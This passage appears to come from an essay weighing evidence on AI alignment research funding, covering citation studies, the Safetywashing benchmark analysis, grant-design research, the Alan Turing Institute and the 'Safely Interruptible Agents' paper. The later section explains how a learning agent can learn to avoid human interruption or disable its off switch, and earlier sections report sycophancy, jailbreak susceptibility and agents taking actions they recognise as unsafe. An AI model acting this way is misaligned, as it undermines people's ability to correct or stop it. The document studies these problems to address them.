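| Tsinghua | 588 | 57 | 145 | 25% |
| MIT | 452 | 74 | 86 | 19% |
| Stanford | 445 | 71 | 93 | 21% |
| Berkeley | 412 | 84 | 87 | 21% |
| Google | 363 | 200 | 119 | 33% |
| Microsoft | 326 | 100 | 86 | 26% |

Google's lead in citations comes mostly from its 119 most-cited articles, which average 540 citations each and account for almost nine-tenths of its total. The gap is much smaller among the remaining articles, where Google averages about 33 citations and Carnegie Mellon about 24.

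These figures cover far more than alignment because ETO wrote its own, very broad definition of AI safety research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning among the notable topics. ETO identifies the articles with a machine learning model, which sometimes selects the wrong ones.

The rankings are also unstable. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, Google came first by number of articles in the previous edition, which covered 2018 to 2023. In the next edition it came seventh, although the two periods share five of their six years. US organisations had 30 per cent of about 45,000 articles in the earlier edition, or roughly 13,500, but only 11,829 in the newer one. US output was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the total. At least part of the change must come from how ETO collected or sorted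 the data.

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from ETO's ten most prolific companies, while Robert Bosch, best known for car parts and power tools, is eighth. The two AI companies publish relatively few papers, and often only on their own websites. A more basic limitation for judging research centres is that the tables list whole organisations. Berkeley's 412 articles include work from Russell's centre and from anyone else on campus whose papers fit the definition. The tables also count every article equally, however influential, so the paper on direct preference optimisation adds at most one to Stanford's 445.

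### Dividing the credit

ETO gives an organisation full credit for every article with at least one of its authors, so the same article can count for several organisations. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) divided the credit instead. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington) and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI).

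Suppose a paper has four authors and 200 citations. Two authors work at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at Oxford, which is outside the study. The two methods give very different results:

| Organisation | Full credit | Divided credit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 paper, 200 citations | 0.5 papers, 100 citations |
| Stanford | 1 paper, 200 citations | 0.25 papers, 50 citations |
| Oxford | 1 paper, 200 citations | Not counted |

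Dividing the credit stops a university from gaining a whole paper because one of its students joined a team of 50. It also treats every author as an equal contributor, which is seldom true. With credit divided in this way, the universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies but received a third fewer citations:

| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
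| Citations | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |
| Safety and reliability papers (included above) | 438 | 255 |

Google DeepMind, which in this study includes the rest of Google, received 69,453 of the companies' citations. OpenAI received credit for only 64 papers, but they averaged 278 citations each.

The universities again published more papers on safety and reliability, 795 against the companies' 383 before credit was divided. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. The companies' influence was greatest in alignment and model testing, while academics had far more influence in research on ethics and bias.

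The study can't settle whether companies in general have more influence than universities. Its six universities are a small part of academia and don't include Oxford, Montreal, Toronto or any in China, while its five companies include most of the leading Western developers. Strauss and his co-authors added research blog posts from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites, but nothing similar from the universities. To find safety papers, they searched for words such as "control" and "testing" and then had a language model judge the titles and abstracts, so some papers are probably misclassified.

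The citation totals omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which applied human feedback to GPT-3 and had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total from 17,709 to about 30,700. The omission understates the companies' lead and shows how much an organisation's total can depend on a single paper.

A count that begins in 2020 also leaves out the early academic work on human feedback and linear probes. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that citations don't measure originality and that universities often establish the ideas that companies later refine.

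### Does company money bring more citations?

A paper written at a university may still depend on a company's money. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) therefore sorts 49,811 papers, published at ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, by the funders named in their acknowledgements.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
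| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None named | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The median company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median paper with public or non-profit funding. Medians are best here because a few heavily cited papers raise the means.

The study's headline result is less reliable. According to the study, 12 per cent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 per cent of those with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. These percentages come from the h-index, the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. The h-index of the company-funded papers was 570, which is 12 per cent of the 4,801 papers in that group. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a paper with other funding needed 893, the h-index of its own group.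 This threshold tends to be higher for larger groups, which favours the small company-funded group.

The link between funding and citations is also weak for individual papers. The study reports a correlation of 0.133 and treats this as explaining 13.3 per cent of the variation in citations, but the correct share is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 per cent. Most of the difference between papers must come from something else, such as topic, quality or the authors' reputation. Companies may also choose to fund groups that were already successful, in which case the money did not cause all of the difference in citations. The study covers AI in general and leaves out NeurIPS, so its findings may not hold for alignment.

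Gnewuch and Ruas describe company-funded research as increasingly insular because it cites other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average. By the same measure, though, papers with other funding or none cited their own group even more. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) sorted papers by institution instead and found the stronger preference in industry. Which group looks more insular seems to depend on how researchers sort the papers.

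### Why people cite a paper

People cite a paper for many reasons besides its quality. Researchers who use a company's software cite the paper that introduced it, as thousands have done with PyTorch, Meta's machine learning library, and those who test a company's model cite the company's report on it. "Direct Preference Optimization", a Stanford paper, relied on human preference comparisons collected by OpenAI and Anthropic, so successful university research can also bring citations to companies. A university group without popular software, models or datasets gets none of these citations, however good its ideas are.

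A well-known name also helps a paper get cited. Some researchers take a big company's name as a sign of careful work, and companies often hire academics who already have many readers. Citations can also come from critics who think the paper is wrong.

Still, it would be unfair to attribute the companies' lead to fame alone. Their staff can run experiments that few universities could afford, and OpenAI's instruction paper deserved attention because it changed how developers train chatbots. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1 per cent, even after allowing for topic. To separate a paper's merit from the access it gives to models, software or data, someone would have to compare papers on the same topic that release none of these.

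### The "Safetywashing" study

Unlike publication counts, benchmarks measure AI systems directly. But a model may score better on a safety test simply because its general knowledge or reasoning has improved. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated which safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. Dan Hendrycks came up with the idea, and his co-authors included researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and Yale.

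The team gathered 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, covering mathematics, medicine and common sense among other subjects. They arranged the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, or PC₁. The capability score of model i is

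score_i = (B · PC₁)_i

This single number captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' results. Next, the team ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5 on safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

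The 12 capability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. A safety benchmark that correlates with capability at a similar or higher level is therefore hard to distinguish from another capability test. The team regarded correlations below 0.4 as low. In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
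| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
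| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. One of these was ETHICS, which Hendrycks, a member of the team, had helped to create.

In 2021 the Oxford team found that larger models tended to do worse on TruthfulQA. By 2024 the pattern had reversed and more capable chat models did better, so a developer could raise its truthfulness score just by training a stronger model. The test may have become a poor measure of truthfulness as a problem separate from general capability, even if it was a good one at first.

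More capable models were not generally better at resisting jailbreaks, which fits the finding that a superhuman Go program could still lose to a silly strategy. They were also more sycophantic and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A company that reported only the benchmarks in the top half of the table could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. The team calls this "safetywashing".

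Depending on the formula, a calibration score can also reflect accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, adds a term that here equals c(1 − c), where c is the model's confidence. It gives the first model 0.24 and the second 0.09, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

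Ren and colleagues think grants contribute to the problem by giving researchers a reason to present capability work as safety research. They also suspect that people accept work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. Both are plausible risks for a university centre whose donors want to fund safety, but Ren and colleagues did not measure how often either happens.

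### Objections to the study

A correlation across models depends on which models are in the sample. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is a forum post summarising the team's results. One reader replied that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by including more models with special safety training. In response, adamk agreed that the figures do not show a causal link and might not hold for later models.

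Another reader noted that a high correlation matters little if all models get nearly the same score, since nobody could then advertise a large improvement. adamk also largely accepted this and said the paper could have explained it better.

The results for research on oversight are open to a different objection. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and QuALITY give researchers tasks for testing ways to supervise a model. The useful comparison in an experiment like sandwiching is between a person supervising with the method and a person supervising without it, both using the same model, so the fact that stronger models answer more questions correctly doesn't count against the experiment. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers often stop holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular. Their example, from image recognition research, shows misuse of the tests but doesn't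 make the original experiments worthless.

The team calls alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine learning research, because theorists' arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would track capability. This is the team's broadest conclusion, and it goes well beyond the data. Some alignment theory concerns systems and situations that no current benchmark covers, so these correlations can't show whether that theory is right. The forum post narrows the claim to abstract arguments about how deep learning will behave, and credits early theorists with the useful idea of corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off.

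A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either, since one that gave out random scores would have a correlation near zero. And some kinds of safety may really improve as models become more capable, so a high correlation can be good news. The team advises leaving such problems to ordinary progress and concentrating on those that more capable models won't solve. This is sensible if the benchmark measures the real problem, but the team admits that it may not.

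### What later studies found

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks that gave unusable rankings. If two tests measure the same thing, they should rank models similarly. Capability tests mostly ranked models similarly, but safety tests with the same label often didn't. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another, although the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The overall pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

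In a typical question from the bias benchmark BBQ, a model reads only that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and its accuracy does not show which. BBQ accuracy was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result companies report for a new model.

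In a comparison of tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Desai and her co-authors caution that weak agreement doesn't prove the tests are badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several different things.

A correlation found in a small sample of models can disappear in a larger one. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety tests for AI agents. Among seven models, those that did well on one test seemed to do badly on another (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The Safetywashing study has a better sample, with 26 models, but its less extreme figures still deserve caution.

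The same team found that a program with no judgement at all could beat real models. A benchmark called R-Judge asks models to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" finds every unsafe record and is right 52.7 per cent of the time. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines those two rates:

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

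Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in several benchmarks, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. Tests of behaviour may therefore be more useful than tests of knowledge. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Ren's team had treated the same site as an alignment benchmark, so researchers disagree about whether it measures capability or alignment.

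A benchmark can measure something distinct from capability and still be a poor measure of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks. Of these, 81 per cent tested only known risks, and 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, which count minor and serious failures equally and ignore how often each situation arises. In one of the paper's examples, a model refused 97.8 per cent of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of hateful or toxic ones. Given how common each kind of request is, the model would fail to refuse about one self-harm request in every 91,000 messages and one hateful or toxic request in every 15,000, so the second failure is about six times as common despite the similar refusal rates.

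### Which signs of progress do these numbers reach?

Paper counts give no evidence of any of the four signs of progress in method. Citation counts give only weak evidence that others have adopted a method, and they don't show whether anyone reproduced the result, made a vague question testable or predicted something correctly. Reading the citing papers to see which ones applied the method would give much better evidence of adoption, but it takes far longer than downloading a citation count.

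A good benchmark can turn a vague question into a testable one, and outsiders can rerun it if they have access to the models. A higher score is evidence for a new method only if the comparison keeps everything else the same. The Stanford team did this when it trained the same starting model with direct preference optimisation and with reinforcement learning. A developer that compares this year's model with last year's has usually changed the data, the size and the training.

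The Safetywashing study does better than most of the benchmarks it examined. It replaced an argument about what counts as safety research with a measurement. Later teams have compared safety tests with capability in similar ways, and Desai's team found a similar overlap with different models. The study has not yet passed the hardest test, which is to make a prediction that proves correct. Safetywashing predicted that sycophancy would follow the same pattern as TruthfulQA, so that more capable models would eventually flatter their users less. Anyone can check this by running the same test on newer models.

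## Do research centres and long grants speed up other sciences?

Nobody seems to have compared researchers at alignment centres with similar researchers outside them. Economists and others have made such comparisons in older sciences, which have more centres and longer records. Most of these studies measure success by papers and citations, which are imperfect measures in those sciences too, although biologists at least broadly agree on what a good experiment looks like.

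### Long grants in the life sciences

The best evidence for long-term funding comes from American biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large charity, with scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's health research agency.

An NIH grant usually pays for a project the scientist has described in advance, and it is hard to renew if the project fails. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints scientists for five years at a time and lets them change direction. The first review is lenient, and anyone who loses the appointment gets about two more years of money to wind down the work. The investigators stay at their own universities, so the study tests the effect of long funding without a new centre.

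The Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks outstanding scientists, who might have done well on any grant. Azoulay and his co-authors therefore compared 73 of its investigators, appointed in the mid-1990s, with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. They gave more weight to the award winners whose earlier records most resembled the investigators'.

The appointment raised a scientist's output by an estimated 39 per cent and the number of papers in the most cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The investigators also published 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers that did worse than their least cited paper from before the appointment, but this was roughly in line with the rise in total output. They moved into new subjects more often. "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished," Azoulay told MIT News.

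The study can't show that the length of the funding caused the difference in results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute also offers prestige, generous budgets and detailed feedback from eminent scientists, and its selectors may have picked scientists whose promise didn't yet show in their publications.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the effect of a grant's length from that of its amount. They offered US academics hypothetical grants whose size and duration varied at random and asked how each would change their research. Longer grants made people more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure, and most effects were small. Answers about hypothetical grants are weaker evidence than behaviour with real ones. Still, most researchers at alignment centres are on temporary contracts, and a ten-year grant to the centre may not make a postdoctoral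 researcher more willing to take risks if they have to find another job within two years.

Patient funding is also harder to do well in alignment than in biology. A biology funder can wait because other laboratories will eventually use a good result or fail to reproduce a bad one. Patient funding also needs reviewers who can tell a good idea that failed from a poor one. After 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute worked under conditions somewhat like those of Howard Hughes investigators, and informed people still disagree about how good its research was.

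### What happens to scientists who join a centre?

Ponomariov and Boardman (2010) write in *Influencing scientists' collaboration and productivity patterns through new institutions* that centres have become the usual policy response to problems that departments, companies and government laboratories have not solved. They used publication records to study university scientists who joined a large, well-established interdisciplinary centre. After joining, the scientists published more and wrote more papers with people from other disciplines, other institutions and industry.

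One successful centre is a small sample, and scientists may join a centre just when they are becoming more productive or more interested in working with others. Counting papers per person can also exaggerate the gain. Suppose two scientists each write two papers a year alone, then join a centre and write three a year together. Each is now credited with three papers, a rise of 50 per cent, but the pair's total has fallen from four to three.

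The finding about collaboration is more useful for alignment, because alignment research spans several departments. It suggests that a centre can get a psychologist and a computer scientist to write papers together, as Berkeley's centre has done.

### Many small grants or a few large ones?

A donor with £5 million could fund one centre or perhaps ten professors. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, looked at how output varied with grant size among 374 researchers in Canada, all of whom had standard government grants for running costs. They assumed that

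I = a × F^b

where I is a researcher's impact over four years, F is the funding, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. If b is 1, twice the money goes with twice the impact. If b is less than 1, each extra dollar goes with less impact than the one before. The table converts their estimates of b into the difference that goes with a doubled grant.

| Field | Papers | Total citations | Citations of the best-cited paper |
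|---|---|---|---|
| Animal biology | +32% | +69% | +48% |
| Chemistry | +79% | +120% | +73% |
| Ecology and evolution | +31% | +66% | +49% |

Most of the figures are below 100 per cent, so larger grants generally went with less impact per dollar. Differences in funding accounted for only 3 to 28 per cent of the variation in how well researchers did, depending on the field and the measure. Researchers whose grants later increased did not, on average, publish more as a result.

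A funder looking for a breakthrough might not mind low average returns, so Fortin and Currie compared one researcher on a double grant with two on ordinary grants. The double-grant researcher's most-cited paper would be expected to get 58 per cent more citations than that of one researcher on an ordinary grant, but 14 per cent fewer than the most-cited paper from the pair. Luck and talent vary so much that funding a second researcher raised the expected citations of the top paper more than doubling one researcher's grant did.

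The evidence for diminishing returns is weaker for citations than for papers. In all three fields, the estimates for total citations were statistically consistent with b = 1, so citations may have risen in proportion to funding. The council also did not assign grants at random, and some went to costlier kinds of research, although it regarded most applicants as having normal costs. The study leaves out the training of students, which Fortin and Currie expect to grow with funding. Training may be the main benefit of a grant for a donor trying to build a field.

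*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) better isolates the effect of a grant by comparing NIH applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed out. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one extra paper over five years, a rise of 7 per cent. One likely reason is that many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. Alignment researchers have fewer other sources of funding, so a grant may make more difference to them.

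Spreading money widely makes particular sense in a field where nobody knows which approach will work, because each extra group is another attempt. But some alignment experiments have a minimum cost. If an experiment needs £80,000 of computing, two separate groups with £40,000 each can't run it. The Canadian data hint at a similar threshold, since more money seemed to make no difference below roughly $16,000 to $25,000 a year. Small groups can get round this by sharing a computing cluster, so a funder doesn't have to choose between one large centre and many groups that can't afford the experiments they need.

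### Small teams and disruptive work

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) studied team size in more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. In *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, they measured whether later researchers treated a piece of work as a replacement for what came before or as an addition to it. The score is

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

where n_i is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, n_j is the number that cite both, and n_k is the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means that the work completely displaced its predecessors, and −1 means that nobody cited it without them.

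If the three numbers are 30, 10 and 60, D is 20/100, or 0.2. Small teams tended to have higher D scores than large teams, which more often developed existing ideas. The difference was largest among the most influential work, and it persisted when the same person moved between small and large teams.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) dispute this measure in *The Disruption Index Suffers from Citation Inflation*. Reference lists have grown longer over the years, which makes a later paper more likely to cite both a work and one of that work's own references. If 10 of the 30 papers in the example had each added one older reference, the numbers would be 20, 20 and 60, and D would fall to 0 even though the original work was the same. In their reanalysis, the link between team size and D was very small, and it reversed beyond about eight authors, with larger teams scoring slightly higher.

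Some of the alignment methods described earlier fit the original pattern. Six people at Stanford found a way to replace most of the usual training process, while 51 at Anthropic combined existing methods and made them work on a large model. But six hand-picked successes can't confirm a disputed statistical trend. D would also be hard to interpret in alignment, because citation databases miss the forums where much of the early work appeared. A paper in a new field may score high because there was little earlier work to displace.

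### Did new centres build other fields?

Open Philanthropy also gave a historical reason for backing Russell's centre at Berkeley. Its impression was that new academic centres are "a very common part of successful philanthropic efforts to build new fields". It based this on an investigation still in progress and named no cases.

Even if the impression is right, it covers only the successful fields, and centres may have been just as common in the failed ones. For example, donors might have tried to build 50 fields and succeeded with ten, nine of which had new centres. If 36 of the 40 failures also had new centres, the share would be 90 per cent in both groups, and donors who founded a centre would have been no more likely to succeed than those who did not.

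A year after the grant, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), which did include disappointments. Two were cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, and the type of nanotechnology that Eric Drexler had championed before he joined Bostrom's institute. Muehlhauser thought advocates in both fields had appealed to the public before they had much scientific credibility, and made scientists hostile. His cases are too few to show how often field-building works, or how much a centre adds.

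Donors have also succeeded both with and without new centres. From the 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation helped to create molecular biology, largely by supporting people in existing laboratories and buying them instruments. The John M. Olin Foundation instead paid for new centres at leading US law schools to promote the use of economics in law. The schools kept teaching the subject after the foundation closed in 2005. Professors with permanent posts led many of the Olin programmes, as they do at Berkeley's centre, and this probably helps to explain why the teaching continued.

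Funders also had clearer signs of success in molecular biology than in law and economics. Biologists could check a molecule's proposed structure against X-ray images. A growing number of courses on law and economics showed that the subject had become established, but not that its answers were right.

### The Alan Turing Institute

Britain's national institute for data science and AI had far more money and official backing than any alignment centre, but its critics say it missed the most important development in its field. Its history shows that an institute can be prominent without being at the front of research.

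The government announced the institute in 2014 with £42 million over five years. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI, chose five founding universities: Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick. AI became part of the institute's remit only in 2017. According to *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), an essay republished on Alec Muffett's blog, the institute had spent more than £250 million by 2025.

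The essay attributes many of the institute's problems to the universities' role. Academics who became fellows kept their main jobs and often spent no more than a couple of days a week at the institute. One former employee called it "a set of sole traders". The founding universities also paid into the institute and received grants from it. In 2019 they paid in £5 million and got back £9.8 million, while newer partners paid in £8 million and got back less than £4 million.

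Crowcroft's insider account, *Ten Years of Turing* (2025), partly differs. He thinks the sums were too small to control how the partners behaved, so their incentives to cooperate were mostly about reputation. He also says the institute had no real assurance of long-term funding. Both accounts describe an institute with little influence over the people who were supposed to do its research.

The essay's most serious charge is that the institute ignored language models. According to the essay, the institute's output did not mention them until early 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous, and its new strategy that year mentioned them once in 66 pages. Senior researchers replied that the models had taken the whole world by surprise. That is a fair defence for failing to predict ChatGPT's success, but a weaker one for ignoring the subject, since national newspapers had covered OpenAI's GPT-2 in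 2019.

The essay relies heavily on anonymous sources, and its tone is hostile. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), by an independent panel, is more balanced. The panel found strong evidence of high-quality research, including work on checking the fairness of AI models and on computer simulations of energy grids, but had concerns about governance, finances and strategy. Some people told the panel that a single university could have done the institute's research, and others disagreed. The panel recommended at least £15 million a year in core funding if the institute met four conditions, and the government agreed to £100 million in 2024.

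The institute also claims that recent work produced environmental forecasts tens of times faster than traditional systems, with thousands of times less computing power (Think Digital Partners, *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities*, 2025). Even the critical essay praises the institute's defence and security programme, which had its own team and research agenda.

Part-time fellows probably made it harder for the institute to change course, but they don't fully explain why it overlooked language models. The essay argues that many senior British academics doubted deep learning, and an institute that draws its staff from university departments is likely to share their doubts. Mila, in Montreal, also works closely with universities, yet it was a leader in deep learning because Bengio and his colleagues already were. An institute's first members may therefore matter more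 than its structure. Alignment centres are especially exposed to this problem because their founders have to choose an approach before anyone can show which one works.

Despite the new money, the institute prepared for large job losses in 2025 and planned to cut a quarter of its projects. According to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025), staff alleged that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had threatened the institute's funding unless it did more defence work, and the institute agreed in August to "step up" such work. The chief executive, Jean Innes, later stepped down.

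Some doubted that narrowing the institute's focus would improve it. *How to reform a National AI Institute?*, a blog post from July 2025, calls the proposal to concentrate on defence and security "asset stripping", though it also describes the rest of the institute's work as uneven. Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at Buckingham, says in Rowsell's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* that the change could shut out many researchers.

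Another independent review of the Alan Turing Institute, in April 2026, again found scientific excellence but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The panel wanted the institute to have a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, and told it to bring back outside scientific advice, according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. Strong research was evidently not enough to satisfy the funder, and the same may have been true for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford.

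The new head, George Williamson, used to run a government unit that builds equipment for Britain's spy agencies. He has adopted national resilience as the institute's main focus and suggested that it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). He also said he had seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities that some people in the industry give for AI wiping out humanity, so the institute is unlikely to become a major centre for alignment research. In October 2026 it advertised a permanent post for a senior scientist in language modelling, at £96,000 to £115,000 a year (Alan Turing Institute, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*). A month later, academic reviewers found "positive progress" on value for money (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value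 for money’*).

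## Do academic incentives stand in the way of solving alignment?

Critics of the Alan Turing Institute blamed many of its problems on the universities that supplied its researchers. Some people in alignment make a broader charge. They think academic careers reward the wrong kind of work, so money for university research will build a field that looks impressive without solving the problem. The argument goes like this:

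1. Academic careers reward papers that reviewers accept.
2. Reviewers mostly accept papers on problems that a researcher can finish fairly quickly with established methods.
3. The hardest questions in alignment are not like that.
4. More money and prestige for academic alignment research will therefore produce more papers, but not solutions.

Even if academic careers work this way, it doesn't strictly follow that academic incentives stand in the way of solving alignment. A tenured professor can ignore the rewards without losing their job, and many small results may add up to a solution.

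Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks academic incentives keep researchers from doing real work on alignment. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI before most universities took any interest. In an online discussion with other researchers, he said that organisations such as Open Philanthropy had tried to sponsor academics to work on alignment, but that the academics "just can't produce what I'd consider to be real work". He thought that anyone who ignored the incentives would go unrewarded, fall behind in the competition for journal space and get little attention. He advised researchers to avoid academic incentives, including review by people with no real interest in the problem. He also named a paper that he thought publication had spoiled, so readers can check at least part of his claim.

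### The paper on interruptible agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how to stop a learning machine from treating human intervention as part of its task. In its example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it back in. If both jobs take equally long, going outside yields only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. A more capable machine might learn to disable its off switch.

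In Berkeley's off-switch game, from the same year, the robot waits for the human because she knows something it doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a machine that learns as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Their main idea was to leave the machine's observations and rewards alone and temporarily override its behaviour. When someone presses the button, the machine follows a policy that the designers chose, such as standing still. Its overall behaviour is then

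INT(π)(a|h) = θₜ I(h) π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a|h)

Here h is everything that has happened so far, π(a|h) is the probability that the machine would choose action a by itself, and π_INT is the policy it follows when interrupted. I(h) is the probability that the designers' rule calls for an interruption, and θₜ sets how reliably the interruption takes effect. If people always stopped the machine in the same place, it could never learn what to do there, so θₜ starts below 1 and approaches 1 over time.

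The machine is safely interruptible if, for any interruption rule and any π_INT, some schedule for θₜ makes its own policy π approach the best possible policy. The two policies are compared in the situations that the machine reaches with interruptions, but on the assumption that no more interruptions will follow.

Two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ on this test. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

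- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state s′
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the machine actually takes next

The reward just received is r, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the machine has just earned 1 by entering a new state. Its best action there is worth 2, but an interruption would force it to take one worth 1. Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 whether or not anyone interrupts. Sarsa's target is also 2 without an interruption, but with one it falls to 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If people interrupt half the time, the move's value under Sarsa averages 1.75. These numbers follow the paper's example, in which the machine can instead keep repeating another action worth 1.8 in total. Since 1.8 is more than 1.75, a machine using Sarsa would learn to avoid the state where people interrupt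 it.

The remedy is a small change called "Safe Sarsa", which calculates its target with an action drawn from the machine's own policy instead of the action the interruption forced on it. Interruptions then stop distorting the estimates, and the machine ends up choosing as well as Q-learning does.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result for an ideal agent that no real computer could run, but which can learn any deterministic computable environment. Their approach requires a button that doesn't always work. Under one schedule that suits Q-learning, the button could work 90 per cent of the time after 100 visits to a state and 99 per cent after 10,000. Under the ideal agent's schedule, θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), the button takes about 22,000 steps to reach 90 per cent and about 10⁴³ to reach 99 per cent.

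### What did publication cost?

Yudkowsky thought the paper was far worse than Armstrong's other work on corrigibility. He complained that equations obscured the idea and that publication had stripped out "all the caveats and any mention of explicit incompleteness".

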